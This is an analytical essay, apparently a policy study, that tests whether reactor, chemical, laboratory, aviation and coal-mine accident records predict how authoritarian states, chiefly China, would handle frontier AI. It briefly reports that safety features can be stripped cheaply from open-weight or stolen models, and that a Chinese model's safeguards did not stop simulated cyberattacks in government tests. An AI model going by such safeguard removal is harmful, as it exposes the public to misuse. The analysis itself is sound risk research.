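# How far physical-industry accident records predict authoritarian handling of frontier AI

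## The claim that accident records predict how a state will handle AI

Since 2023, several American security analysts have argued that authoritarian states, especially China, will probably handle powerful AI models badly. They base much of this argument on past accidents in those states' reactors, factories, railways and hospitals. Officials have to judge whether an authoritarian state that built or stole a leading AI model would run it less safely than a democracy would. Their answer affects export controls on chips, the sharing of safety research and how much risk they accept at home to stay ahead. Outsiders can see little of how AI developers work, especially in a country that censors its press, and serious AI accidents are too recent to form a long series, so accidents in older industries are the closest evidence available.

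Here, an authoritarian state is one whose voters cannot remove its rulers in free elections and whose government restricts the press, the courts and independent organisations. Its accident record is its known accidents relative to how much of the relevant activity it carried out. A country with a thousand chemical plants can have more explosions than a country with ten, even if each of its plants is safer.

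A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability of its time. Anyone who holds its weights, the numbers produced by training, can run the model and alter it. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models private and sell access. Other developers, many of them Chinese, release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. A company can withdraw access to a private model, but it can't recall weights that thousands of people have copied. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, put the cost of stripping the safeguards from one recent Chinese open-weight model at a few thousand dollars of computing. "Handling" here means how an organisation tests, contains, secures, releases and monitors a model, and how it responds when something goes wrong.

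### From Chernobyl to Chinese AI

The best-known version of this argument is *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe*, a 2023 *Foreign Affairs* article by Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They begin with the 1986 Chernobyl disaster in Soviet Ukraine, where a flawed reactor design, a series of operators' mistakes and what they call "authoritarian crisis bungling" released 400 times the radiation of the Hiroshima bomb. Until then, most people worried about nuclear technology had focused on missiles. Drexel and Kelley think the present rivalry over AI is similarly drawing attention to autonomous weapons and away from accidents, and they hold that "the danger of AI accidents is most severe in China".

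Drexel and Kelley write that in the United States, the press covers a disaster and legislators respond, as Ohio's did after a train carrying toxic chemicals derailed at East Palestine in 2023. In China, they write, the party suppresses the coverage and falsifies death tolls. Citizens who never learn of a failure cannot demand reform, and business owners who face little accountability take chances with safety. Drexel and Kelley call the result "disaster amnesia". Their examples include tainted milk, a high-speed train collision and a rocket that fell on a town.

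Drexel and Kelley also connect this amnesia to optimism about technology. In an Ipsos survey published in 2022, nearly four in five Chinese respondents thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, against 35 percent of Americans. A poll of the public is weak evidence about the people who train models. Drexel and Kelley add surveys of engineers in American AI labs, who seem if anything more cautious than the public, but they give no matching figure for China and rely on remarks by technology leaders there. Kelley herself put less weight on the poll in Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, saying that optimism alone does not make China more dangerous. She worried instead about the loose safety habits, ambition and suppression of bad news that contribute to it.

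Drexel and Kelley also point to China's ambition. They observe that a challenger in a contest between great powers usually accepts more risk than the incumbent, and China aims to lead the world in AI by 2030. Their examples here are government programmes rather than accidents: the Great Leap Forward, whose famine killed an estimated 30 million people, and the one-child policy. Both did enormous harm, much of it by doing what their planners intended. They are evidence of how the party pursues targets, but poor evidence of how often Chinese engineers let equipment fail.

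The article has stronger evidence about how states respond to accidents than about how likely they are to cause them. Officials who fear losing their posts hide early warnings from their superiors, which lets small failures grow. The Chinese government concealed the 2002 SARS outbreak for about four months. It then spent $850 million on public health mechanisms meant to prevent another cover-up, but officials again withheld what they knew in the first weeks of COVID-19. These two cases are the article's best evidence that the problem is durable, because it recurred after the state had identified it and tried to correct it. They are evidence only about response, though, and a country could be no more likely than others to cause an accident but much more likely to let one spread, so forecasters need to predict the two separately.

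Drexel and Kelley concede that China's AI drive had "not yet produced any crises" when they wrote, and that the United States also faced a high risk of damaging failures because it led in the most advanced and therefore riskiest systems. They answer the objection that China regulates AI more readily than the United States by arguing that many of its rules serve to keep companies obedient and to suppress information that threatens the regime. They answer the objection that China lags in AI by arguing that developers can steal, copy or clone advanced models and strip out the safety features. In the interview, both were unsure how much influence China's own AI safety researchers had.

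Drexel and his colleague Caleb Withers sharpened the claim a year later in CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024). They wrote that perhaps the "most underappreciated feature" of emerging catastrophic AI risks is "the outsized likelihood of AI catastrophes originating from China". They attributed this likelihood to the party's efforts to accelerate AI, its record of mismanaging crises, and its censorship of information on accidents.

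That sentence depends on how Drexel and Withers define a catastrophe. They mean an event that calls for the highest level of state response and whose effects are at first "unmanageable or mismanaged", with large losses of life or economic vitality. If the same model failure occurs in two countries and only one government bungles the response, only that country may have had a catastrophe by this definition. So part of the "outsized likelihood" follows from China's poor response record, whether or not Chinese developers make more mistakes.

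The same report sorts the sources of AI catastrophe into four groups: new capabilities, technical faults, the integration of AI into complex systems, and the conditions under which people develop it. The argument about China draws mainly on the last group, which includes "deficient safety cultures", competitive pressure and underinvestment in safety research. Safety culture means the shared habits that determine whether people in an organisation report, stop and fix hazards when they are under pressure. Drexel returned to the subject in CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), where he compared three ways the United States and China shape catastrophic risk (diplomatic agreements, industry forums and domestic safety cultures). He judged that China's safety culture was probably the greatest danger, despite the government's regulations, and suggested that spreading American AI faster than China spreads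 its own might reduce risk more than limited safety agreements with Beijing would.

A policy of that kind does harm if its premise is wrong. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that AI companies and their allies in the United States already use a supposed arms race with China to justify discarding safety thresholds that American engineers worked out during the Cold War. The paper draws on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped to found quantitative risk analysis. Starr thought that autocracies and military organisations set acceptable risk by what preserves the regime, whereas democracies also weigh the harm to each individual. His view gives Drexel and Kelley a theoretical reason, independent of any list of disasters, to expect political systems to differ. Khlaaf and Myers West apply it to the United States, which in their view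 is moving towards the autocratic approach in its military use of AI. If they are right, a democracy can adopt that approach under competitive pressure while its elections continue unchanged, which makes the type of government a less reliable guide to how a state will handle AI.

### Four links, each of which can fail

Without its examples, the argument is a chain of four claims.

1. The state's accident record is really worse than a democracy's, after allowing for the amount of activity and for accidents that went unreported.
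2. The cause is a lasting trait of the political system. Poverty, breakneck growth or a bad reactor design would not count, since a state can leave those behind without changing its politics.
3. That trait governs AI developers too, and not only mines, chemical plants and local health offices.
4. AI hazards respond to the trait, so that a developer subject to it has more failures, or worse ones, than a developer that is not.

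The last two claims together are a question of transfer, that is, whether a pattern from one setting also holds in another.

A country's accident record helps predict how it will handle AI only if the causes of the accidents also affect its AI companies. Suppose country A, which is authoritarian, has five explosions per thousand chemical plants each year, and country B, a democracy, has one. If the whole difference comes from A's old equipment and from owners too poor to replace it, the record gives no reason to expect trouble at A's leading AI company, which has plenty of money and new machines. Suppose instead that the ratio is the same, but the explosions cluster at plants whose managers hid leaks from inspectors because an honest report would have ended their careers. A forecaster would then have reason to worry about an AI company whose managers answer to the same officials.

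Doubts about the individual claims also compound. Someone who gives the first claim an 80 percent chance of being true, and each later one an 80 percent chance if those before it are true, should give the whole chain about 41 percent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). In practice each claim can be partly true, so problems with the claims usually weaken the forecast rather than invalidate it. If the chain does fail, the accident record gives no reason to expect the state to handle AI badly, though there may still be other reasons to expect it.

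Drexel and Kelley give more evidence for some links in the chain than for others. They list grave events in China's accident record but give no rates, so a reader cannot tell how much of the list's length is due to the country's size and rapid industrialisation. On AI developers, they offer little beyond the optimism already described and the government's appetite for risk. By August 2024, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) saw "mounting evidence" in Chinese research papers, public statements and government documents that China shared the concern about extreme AI risks. Stated concern may not change what a company does under a deadline, but unlike the industrial cases, it is direct evidence about AI.

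Drexel and Kelley use three precedents for the hazards of AI. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading wiped out about a trillion dollars of share value within minutes. Drug researchers used AI to generate 40,000 potential biochemical weapons in under six hours. NotPetya, malicious software that Russia aimed at Ukraine in 2017, infected computers around the world. None of the three is Chinese, and the crash took place in American markets. They show that software failures can be sudden and large, but not whether censorship or frightened officials would make such failures more common. NotPetya may be an exception, since it was an attack by an authoritarian state that lost control of it.

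The prediction also depends heavily on the reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate how likely a new case is to go wrong. Chernobyl can be classed as a Soviet reactor accident, an accident under an authoritarian government, or an accident with a young technology that rival powers were rushing to develop. Drexel and Kelley class it as an accident under authoritarian government, and so treat it as evidence against Chinese companies nearly four decades later. A later commentary from the same think tank, CNAS (2025), groups Chernobyl with Three Mile Island, the 1979 reactor accident in Pennsylvania, and warns Washington that one large AI disaster could destroy public trust and leave the United States behind. Both uses are reasonable, but the choice of class is a judgement about causes. Someone who has already put Chernobyl in the authoritarian class cannot then cite it as independent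 proof that authoritarianism was the cause.

### Which authoritarian states are near the frontier

In late 2026, China is the only authoritarian state whose companies build models close to the frontier. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with dozens of Chinese companies producing competitive models behind them. The better-known Chinese companies include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent.

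Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones vary with the measure. On an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests, every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and Chinese models trailed by four to fourteen months, with an average of seven. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in the spring of 2026. On the tests DeepSeek chose to publish, the gap looked closer to two months. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in November that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's output.

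Stanford's 2026 AI Index, by contrast, put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at only 2.7 percent, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). A gap that small is consistent with a lag of most of a year, because strong models now all score near the top of the older tests. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek's model scored 90 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions, against 96 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but 32 against 71 on difficult hacking challenges.

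The gap has also moved fastest lately in hacking. British and American government testers examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July, and the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well short of the leaders. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Two months later, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model held back five months earlier as too dangerous for general release. The committee was making a case for restricting Chinese models, and the developer has a commercial interest,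 but the US standards agency also called Zhipu's model the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet. In 2024, Drexel and Withers could say that AI did not yet obviously alter catastrophic risk in any one domain, but that is now out of date for cybersecurity.

The number of Chinese developers complicates any single forecast for "China". DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, Zhipu came out of Tsinghua University, and Gul describes the food-delivery company Meituan as one of the stronger newcomers of 2026. If a trait of the political system governs how Chinese firms handle AI, it must affect all of these companies, though not necessarily equally.

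Russia, North Korea and the Gulf monarchies have no developer that rivals the Chinese ones. Russian and Gulf organisations train their own models, and the Gulf states also invest in AI and host data centres. North Korea, and Russia if it wants the best systems, are more likely to download or steal a powerful model than to build one. Epoch AI found that in the first months of 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months, so a state with no frontier developer can still hold something close to a frontier model. When a state downloads or steals its model, the forecast has to cover how it secures the weights, what it connects the model to, and whether anyone reports failures to their superiors, rather than how a domestic developer tests the model.

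## What the physical record shows, and how much

Nobody outside a country sees its accidents directly. An analyst in Washington sees a count of reported accidents, which is the product of four quantities:

reported accidents = amount of activity × accident rate × chance of detection × chance of reporting

The amount of activity might be flights, tonnes of coal or years of reactor operation, and the accident rate is the number of accidents per unit of that activity. Detection means somebody notices the failure, and reporting means the outside world then hears of it, so the last term is the chance that a detected failure is reported.

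Suppose countries A and B have 1,000 chemical plants each. In A, 4 percent of plants have a serious leak in a given year, managers notice 75 percent of the leaks, and the public hears of 40 percent of those. That makes 12 reported leaks (1,000 × 0.04 × 0.75 × 0.4). In B, 2 percent of plants have a serious leak, managers notice 80 percent of the leaks, and the public hears of 75 percent of those. That also makes 12, although A's plants are twice as likely to leak. If A freed its press, its count would rise without any change in how often its plants leaked.

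So a raw count mixes all four terms together. Analysts can usually find the amount of activity, but they have to guess at detection and reporting, which vary with the kind of accident. Thousands of people see and film a warehouse explosion in a port city, while a laboratory worker's infection can be mistaken for flu. Large explosions are therefore a fairer basis for comparing open and closed countries than near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not).

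Authoritarian states publish less data. V-Dem's *Democracies Supply More, and More Transparent Data than Autocracies* (2022) cites a finding that a country's reporting of World Bank development indicators rises by 13 percentage points when it moves from autocracy to a good democracy, after allowing for the state's capacity to collect data. But this doesn't justify a standard correction to authoritarian states' figures. *On the Manipulation of Information by Governments*, which compares official and unofficial figures from 134 countries, estimates that about half of governments misreported Covid deaths in 2020 and 2021. Misreporting was more common where governments faced few constraints and in countries with a communist past, but also in countries that held elections.

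### Reactors, chemical plants and laboratories

Both kinds of state have had serious accidents in all three of the industries that analysts cite most. (Secret weapons programmes drop out of the comparison, since outsiders know neither their activity nor most of their failures.)

The Soviet government kept silent about Chernobyl for two days, until detectors at a Swedish power station picked up the fallout. At Three Mile Island in 1979, half the core melted, but the containment building held nearly all the radioactive material. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami knocked out the cooling and three cores melted. A Japanese parliamentary commission called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the operator, its regulator and the government. The operator, TEPCO, avoided the word "meltdown" for two months and later admitted that its president had told staff not to use it.

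China had 59 reactors in operation at the end of 2025, according to Yicai Global's *China May Overtake US as World's Top Nuclear Power Operator by 2030*, and none has had a known meltdown. The best-documented fault at a Chinese reactor came to light through a foreign partner. In 2021 a French company that had helped to build the Taishan plant, west of Hong Kong, warned the US government about a build-up of radioactive gas there. After CNN reported the warning, Chinese officials confirmed damage to about five fuel rods. The trade press now reports smaller events at the plant, including two in 2026 that were both rated level 0 on the international scale (Nuclear Engineering International, 2026). In one of them, staff removed two small foreign objects from a steam generator.

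The world's deadliest chemical accident happened in a democracy. Gas from a pesticide plant at Bhopal in India, run by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, killed at least 3,800 people in 1984, and many estimates are several times higher. In China, explosions at a Tianjin warehouse in 2015 killed 173 people, counting the missing, after its owners bribed officials for permission to store dangerous chemicals. In 2019 a plant at Xiangshui blew up and killed 78, a year after inspectors listed 13 hazards there. In the United States, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005, and another killed 15 people at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, in 2013. The federal workplace safety agency had last inspected the depot in 1985.

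Laboratories are the hardest of the three to compare. Researchers at China's national virology institute in Beijing caught SARS at work in 2004, and the outbreak that followed infected nine people and killed one. In Lanzhou in 2019, a vaccine factory used expired disinfectant and let brucella bacteria escape in its exhaust. City officials eventually counted more than 10,000 people who tested positive. In 2014, the US Centers for Disease Control exposed about 75 of its staff to live anthrax that colleagues thought they had killed. Weeks later, a government scientist found vials of smallpox in a storeroom near Washington. They had been there since the 1950s, and even in a democracy with a free press they went unreported because nobody had noticed them.

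Two of the three best-known reactor accidents and the worst chemical accident happened in democracies, so these cases don't support the simple claim that accidents are mainly a problem of authoritarian states. They give more support to the narrower claim that authoritarian states respond worse to accidents, since Soviet silence delayed protection for people living near Chernobyl. TEPCO's evasions show that companies in democracies can hide bad news too, though a Japanese parliamentary commission was able to publish an account of the Fukushima failure the following year. These cases can't provide accident rates without a measure of each industry's activity, and of the three industries, only reactors have activity that is easy to count.

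### How little a clean record proves

China's reactors have had no severe accident. That is good news, but what it can prove is limited, and statisticians can easily calculate the limit.

Let p be the chance of a severe accident in one reactor in one year. If reactor-years are independent, the chance of N reactor-years without an accident is (1 − p)^N. The largest p still reasonably compatible with a clean record makes this chance 5 percent. Solving (1 − p)^N = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who report that an operation has had no complications. A surgeon with 100 clean operations can rule out a complication rate above about 3 percent, but not one of 2 percent.

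N for China can be estimated from the growth of its reactor fleet. *China safely expands nuclear power capacity* (Hou, 2026) reports that the number of operating reactors had quadrupled since 2012, which implies growth from about 15 to 59. If growth was steady, an average of 37 reactors ran over those 13 years, for about 480 reactor-years. The small fleet that ran between 1991 and 2012 adds roughly 140 more, bringing the total to a little over 600. The absence of severe accidents therefore rules out little except rates above 3/600, or one per 200 reactor-years. With 59 reactors running, that rate would mean a meltdown somewhere in China every three or four years.

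For comparison, the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima wrecked five reactor cores between them, in about 20,000 reactor-years of civil operation worldwide. That is one per 4,000 reactor-years. The chance that China would have a clean record after 600 reactor-years depends on how its reactors compare with this average:

| True danger of Chinese reactors | Severe accidents per reactor-year | Chance of none in 600 reactor-years |
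|---|---|---|
| Same as the world average | 1 in 4,000 | 86% |
| Four times the average | 1 in 1,000 | 55% |
| Ten times the average | 1 in 400 | 22% |
| Twenty times the average | 1 in 200 | 5% |

Someone who began with even odds that China's reactors were average or four times as dangerous should now be about 61 percent confident that they are average, a small shift after more than three decades of operation. China would need 12,000 reactor-years without an accident to bring the upper bound on its accident rate down to the world average. That would take about another century even if all 112 reactors it has built, begun or approved were running today.

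The calculation treats reactor-years as alike and independent, though neither is quite true. One tsunami wrecked three cores at Fukushima, and much of China's fleet is too young to have shown the faults of age. But engineers know far more about a reactor than its accident count. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, by Winkler, Smith and Fryback, explains how such prior knowledge changes how one should read a count of zero. The designs of Chinese reactors are a better reason for confidence in them than their own clean record. Most descend from French, American and Russian pressurised-water designs with long records elsewhere, and none shares the Chernobyl design.

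A single accident adds little information about the underlying accident rate. After one event, the 95 percent range for the true rate runs from about one-fortieth of the observed rate to five and a half times it. The Soviet Union and the United States each had one civil meltdown of this severity, so the count cannot establish which country ran its reactors more safely. The case against the Soviet programme rests on what investigators learned about the reactor's design and the people who ran it.

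The same arithmetic applies to China's lack of an AI disaster so far. A dozen developers working for three years make 36 developer-years, so the record does not rule out a risk of 3/36, or about 8 percent, per developer per year.

### One government, four industries

Chernobyl, Bhopal and Texas City differ in wealth, technology and decade as well as politics. Comparing industries within one country removes some of those differences. Chinese airlines, power companies, coal mines and chemical firms operate under the same party, censors and courts. If authoritarian rule set a country's level of safety by itself, all four should have worse safety records than their counterparts in democracies.

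In civil aviation, authoritarian China appears to have a lower accident rate than North America. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), counts accidents by the region where an airline is registered. From 2021 to 2025, North Asia averaged 0.18 accidents per million flights, compared with 1.33 for North America. In 2025 North Asia had one accident, a tail strike that killed nobody, while North America had 16. Chinese airlines made 5.4 million of North Asia's roughly six million flights in 2024, so the regional rate mostly reflects their record.

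Some of that gap could come from reporting. IATA's definition includes damage above a million dollars even when nobody is hurt, and an airline might repair a scraped tail without reporting it. It could not hide a crashed airliner, and the Chinese record on crashes is also good. CAAC's *2024 年民航行业发展统计公报* (2025), the annual bulletin of China's aviation regulator, puts the rate of major accidents over ten years at 0.024 per million flights, or about one in 42 million. That fits the single disaster of the decade, the 2022 China Eastern crash, which killed 132 people. A rate based on one event is very uncertain, and the true rate could be as high as one in 7.5 million. IATA's figure for fatal accidents worldwide is one in 5.6 million. The definitions differ slightly, but Chinese airlines, unlike Chinese reactors, have operated enough to show that they are probably no worse than average.

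The China Eastern crash also shows that a state can run an industry safely and still hide what went wrong. American investigators had read the flight recorder because the aircraft was a Boeing, and on 1 May 2026 they released their data in response to a records request. According to Insurance Journal's *Fatal 2022 China Plane Crash Points to Midflight Fuel Cutoff* (2026), the data showed that someone had moved the fuel switches in flight, which shut down the engines. China has published no final report. Its regulator refused a request for information on national security grounds, according to AirlineGeeks' *Report on Deadly Crash Withheld Over National Security Concerns*. But secrecy about investigations does not vary consistently with political system either. For accidents between 2019 and 2023, IATA found that states had completed 67 percent of the required reports in North Asia and 78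 percent in North America. The highest share, 81 percent, was in Russia and its neighbours in the Commonwealth of Independent States, most of them authoritarian. Airlines there had 2.26 accidents per million flights, more than twelve times the North Asian rate.

For decades, coal mining was the opposite case. Chinese mines killed an average of 7,619 people a year between 1996 and 2000, according to Eco-Business' *China cites rise in coal deaths despite drive to cut output*. By 2014 the number had fallen to 931, even though China was mining far more coal. Mining Monthly's *Chinese mines safer but deaths still mounting* gives a rate of 0.374 deaths per million tonnes for 2012, down by a third in one year, and reports that the government had closed more than 9,000 small mines since 2006. The Chinese rate was about 17 times the American one in 2012, when about 20 miners died in American coal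 mines that produced a little over 900 million tonnes, or roughly 0.02 deaths per million. Geology and machinery account for part of the gap, since most American coal comes from surface mines and most Chinese coal from underground.

Recent Chinese figures look much better, but they also show how much depends on the reporting term. In January 2026 the mine safety office for Shanxi, the main coal province, announced that deaths per million tonnes had fallen by 73.7 percent since 2021, according to GMT8 Press' *During the "14th Five-Year Plan" period, Shanxi's coal production increased* (2026). SX Coal's *Summary of China's main coal mine ancients in 2025* (2026) mentions an unofficial national count of 38 deaths in 2025. China mined 4.85 billion tonnes that year, according to Dialogue Earth (2026), so 38 deaths would mean 0.008 per million tonnes. That would make Chinese mines safer per tonne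 than American mines were in 2012, which is hard to believe. It is more likely that the count missed most of the deaths.

Four months after the Shanxi announcement, an explosion at the province's Liushenyu mine killed 82 people (Reuters, *China's June coal output falls 9.7% year-on-year after mine accident*, 2026), more than twice the unofficial national total for 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that the national regulator had listed the mine as disaster-prone in 2024 because of its gas, and that the company's blueprints did not match the real tunnels, which slowed the rescue. A worker quoted in BBC's *Secret tunnels and unregistered workers* said the company kept tracking devices out of the mine because they would have exposed illegal digging. Zhang's *In China's coal country, party chief called to account* (2026) reported that the county's party chief, who had inspected the mine a few months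 before the blast, was under investigation.

The United States has had a similar case. An explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners in 2010, and federal investigators found that the company had kept two sets of safety records and left hazards out of the set it showed inspectors. American mines are still far safer on average, but elections and a free press did not prevent the deception.

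The chemical industry's record is closer to coal's than to aviation's, but the evidence is thinner because plants differ so much in size and contents that a rate per plant means little. Official figures reported by SX Coal show that accidents across all Chinese workplaces fell by 9.4 percent in 2025 and deaths by 7.7 percent. The central government also sent 22 inspection task forces around the country that year (Jiang 2026, *Workplace accidents and deaths decline in 2025*). That is a small number for a country with many thousands of chemical firms, and at both Xiangshui and Liushenyu, officials had found hazards that the owners then left in place.

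| Industry in China | Record | Operators | Scrutiny from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil aviation | One major accident in about 42 million flights | 66 airlines, with three state groups flying nearly two-thirds of the hours | Heavy: foreign manufacturers, airports and crash investigators |
| Nuclear power | No known meltdown in about 600 reactor-years | A handful of state companies | Moderate: foreign designers and international reviews |
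| Coal mining | 7,619 deaths a year in the late 1990s, 931 in 2014, 82 in one blast in 2026 | Thousands of mines, many of them small until the closures | Very little |
| Chemicals | 173 deaths at Tianjin in 2015, 78 at Xiangshui in 2019 | Many thousands of firms | Uneven, mostly from foreign customers and partners |

Compared with North America, then, China had about a seventh of the accident rate in aviation and some 17 times the death rate in coal. The political system was the same in both industries, so it cannot by itself explain the difference. It also cannot by itself explain changes over time. Chinese airlines were dangerous in the early 1990s, when one crash near Xi'an killed 160 people, and they have become safer under the same ruling party.

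A defender of the argument from accident records could reply that safety under an authoritarian government depends on its leaders' priorities. Such a government can make an industry very safe when its leaders care about it, and can let another kill thousands of people a year because the victims have no vote and no free press. This explanation fits the Chinese figures better than the claim that authoritarian states are careless everywhere. It also changes the forecast, because a forecaster would first have to ask whether the leadership wants AI to be safe, in what sense, and whether it can make developers comply. The answers could differ between two authoritarian states, or between two decades in the same state.

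A good safety record does not guarantee future safety. Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) warns that the aviation industry can no longer assume high reliability because it achieved it in the past, and cites the January 2025 collision near Washington, which killed 67 people. Growth may also make the safety record of China's reactors harder to maintain. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA, 2026) counted 36 reactors under construction there in May. According to Nuclear Engineering International, international experts who reviewed China's nuclear regulator praised its use of technology but discussed a shortage of staff as the fleet expands.

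### Comparing many countries at once

The largest cross-country study that bears on the question, Tselios and Tompkins's *Can we prevent disasters using socioeconomic and political policy tools?*, finds little sign that political systems matter on average. It combined eight databases covering 224 countries from 1960 to 2016 and estimated the chance that a country would have a natural or technological disaster in a given year. Income, education and population density mattered more than politics. Poorer countries had more disasters, though this effect was weaker for technological disasters than for natural ones.

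Tselios and Tompkins found weak evidence that countries with freer speech and more accountable governments had more disasters, mainly natural ones. Their maps show a high disaster risk in Switzerland, Canada and New Zealand, and a low one in Turkmenistan, Eritrea and Equatorial Guinea. They suspect a problem with the data on governance. The reporting identity suggests another reason, which is that countries like Eritrea may report fewer of their disasters. The disaster database includes an event if it killed ten people, affected a hundred, or led to a state of emergency or an appeal for foreign help, but only if someone reports it.

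The study's design also limits what it could have found, because it compares each country with itself at other times. This removes the effect of anything permanent, such as an earthquake zone, and most of the effect of a political system that never changed. China was authoritarian in every year of the study, so its data contain almost no information about how democracy would change its accident rate. The estimates come from countries whose politics shifted, and those countries were often going through other upheavals at the time.

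Corruption has a clearer link to accidents. Yamamura (2011), in *Public sector corruption and the probability of technological disasters*, used data from 98 countries and found that more corrupt ones had more technological disasters, after controlling for income, population, the size of government and each country's lasting features, including how democratic it was. The result fits Tianjin, where bribes bought the permits. Because the study controlled for how democratic each country was, the result would apply equally to a corrupt democracy.

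The most direct evidence of a difference between political systems concerns countries under economic pressure. *Do sanctions spell disaster?* (2020) starts from the idea that companies in sanctioned countries lose revenue and cut spending on safety, and that elected governments have more reason to prevent these cuts because voters can remove them from office. It concludes that damage from industrial accidents rises under sanctions in non-democracies and stays level in democracies. If that is right, the effect of the political system depends on whether money is short.

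Wealth confounds all such comparisons because it affects both politics and accidents, and can make one look like the cause of the other. Most rich countries are democracies, and rich countries can afford newer equipment and more inspectors. *The Risk Implications of Globalisation*, which examines 105 industrial disasters with multiple deaths, concludes that workers in industrialising countries still face far greater hazards than those in developed ones. Bhopal fits that pattern, and so does the long fall in Chinese mining deaths, which happened while China grew richer under the same political system.

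### Which of these industries AI development resembles

Four features separate the safer Chinese industries from the more dangerous ones: foreigners examine them, they need customers or partners abroad, the central government watches them closely, and a few large operators dominate them. These features suggest that China's leading AI developers are more like its airlines than its coal mines. There are dozens of them rather than thousands, Beijing regards AI as a national priority, and the developers want users around the world. Foreigners can also test what they release, as British and American government testers did with Moonshot's Kimi K3.

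Frontier AI is less like aviation before a model is released. An airliner's manufacturer, its insurers and the airports it flies to can all see something of how an airline maintains it, and under an international convention the countries where it was designed and built may take part in the investigation if it crashes. No such arrangement gives foreigners access to a Chinese developer's training runs, its security or its internal use of a model. Outsiders can see about as much of these as they can of a chemical plant's operations, and they may learn of a failure only if it becomes too large to hide.

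The smaller companies that download an open-weight model, alter it and connect it to their own systems are more like the small mines and chemical firms. There are too many for inspectors to visit them all, and few foreigners look at them. The same is true of small companies in the United States, as the fertiliser depot in Texas showed.

Timing also weakens the comparison with aviation. Chinese airlines became safe after a series of fatal crashes, when the regulator rewrote its rules along American lines with help from Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration. The regulator adopted methods that other countries had worked out over decades of accidents. Nobody has yet worked out equivalent methods for frontier AI, so a Chinese government trying to repeat what it did with its airlines would have much less to copy.

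## Which causes of industrial accidents also operate in AI development

Some causes of accidents in reactors, mines and aircraft can also affect the people who build AI, even though nobody can convert deaths per million tonnes of coal into failures per AI model. Forecasters therefore need to know which causes these are, and which of them depend on the type of government.

### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

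The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. Interactive complexity means that parts affect each other in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot quickly understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part soon changes others, which leaves little time to correct a mistake. The reactor at Three Mile Island had both properties. A relief valve stuck open, the instruments gave partly contradictory readings, and the operators, who had trained for different faults, misunderstood the reactor's condition and acted on that misunderstanding.

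Perrow doubted that more safeguards would prevent industrial accidents, because each safeguard is another part that can fail or interact with the rest. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, give the example of a demonstration reactor in Michigan, where part of the core melted in 1966 after a piece of zirconium that engineers had added as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant. Dulac, Marais and Leveson accept Perrow's point about safeguards but think he is too pessimistic, since engineers can also make a system simpler or separate its parts.

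Researchers at Berkeley studied organisations that could have failed disastrously many times but had not, including American aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the power grid. These "high-reliability organisations" treated small anomalies as warnings and let the person nearest a problem make urgent decisions. On a carrier, the most junior sailor on deck can stop a landing. According to *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), such freedom need not produce chaos if everyone shares the same goals. But researchers cannot work out how often organisations with particular habits fail by studying only disasters or only successes.

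In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against each other using the safety record of American nuclear weapons. The United States had never had an accidental nuclear war, which seemed to favour the Berkeley researchers, but Sagan found a series of close calls in formerly classified archives. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots ran to their nuclear-armed interceptors. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

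Sagan concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's theory better than the Berkeley view, though a defender of the Berkeley view could answer that the officer improvised in time, as people in reliable organisations do. Whichever reading is right, the armed forces of a democracy kept these near misses from the public for decades.

Perrow's theory implies that connecting a model to the internet, to the developer's own code and to other AI systems will produce failures that nobody foresaw, whether the developer is in San Francisco or Beijing. The remedy is to loosen the connections, for example by testing models on isolated computers and releasing them in stages. Dulac and colleagues think air traffic control is safe because its parts are loosely connected in this way. Controllers keep aircraft far apart and divide the sky into sectors, so one mistake rarely spreads.

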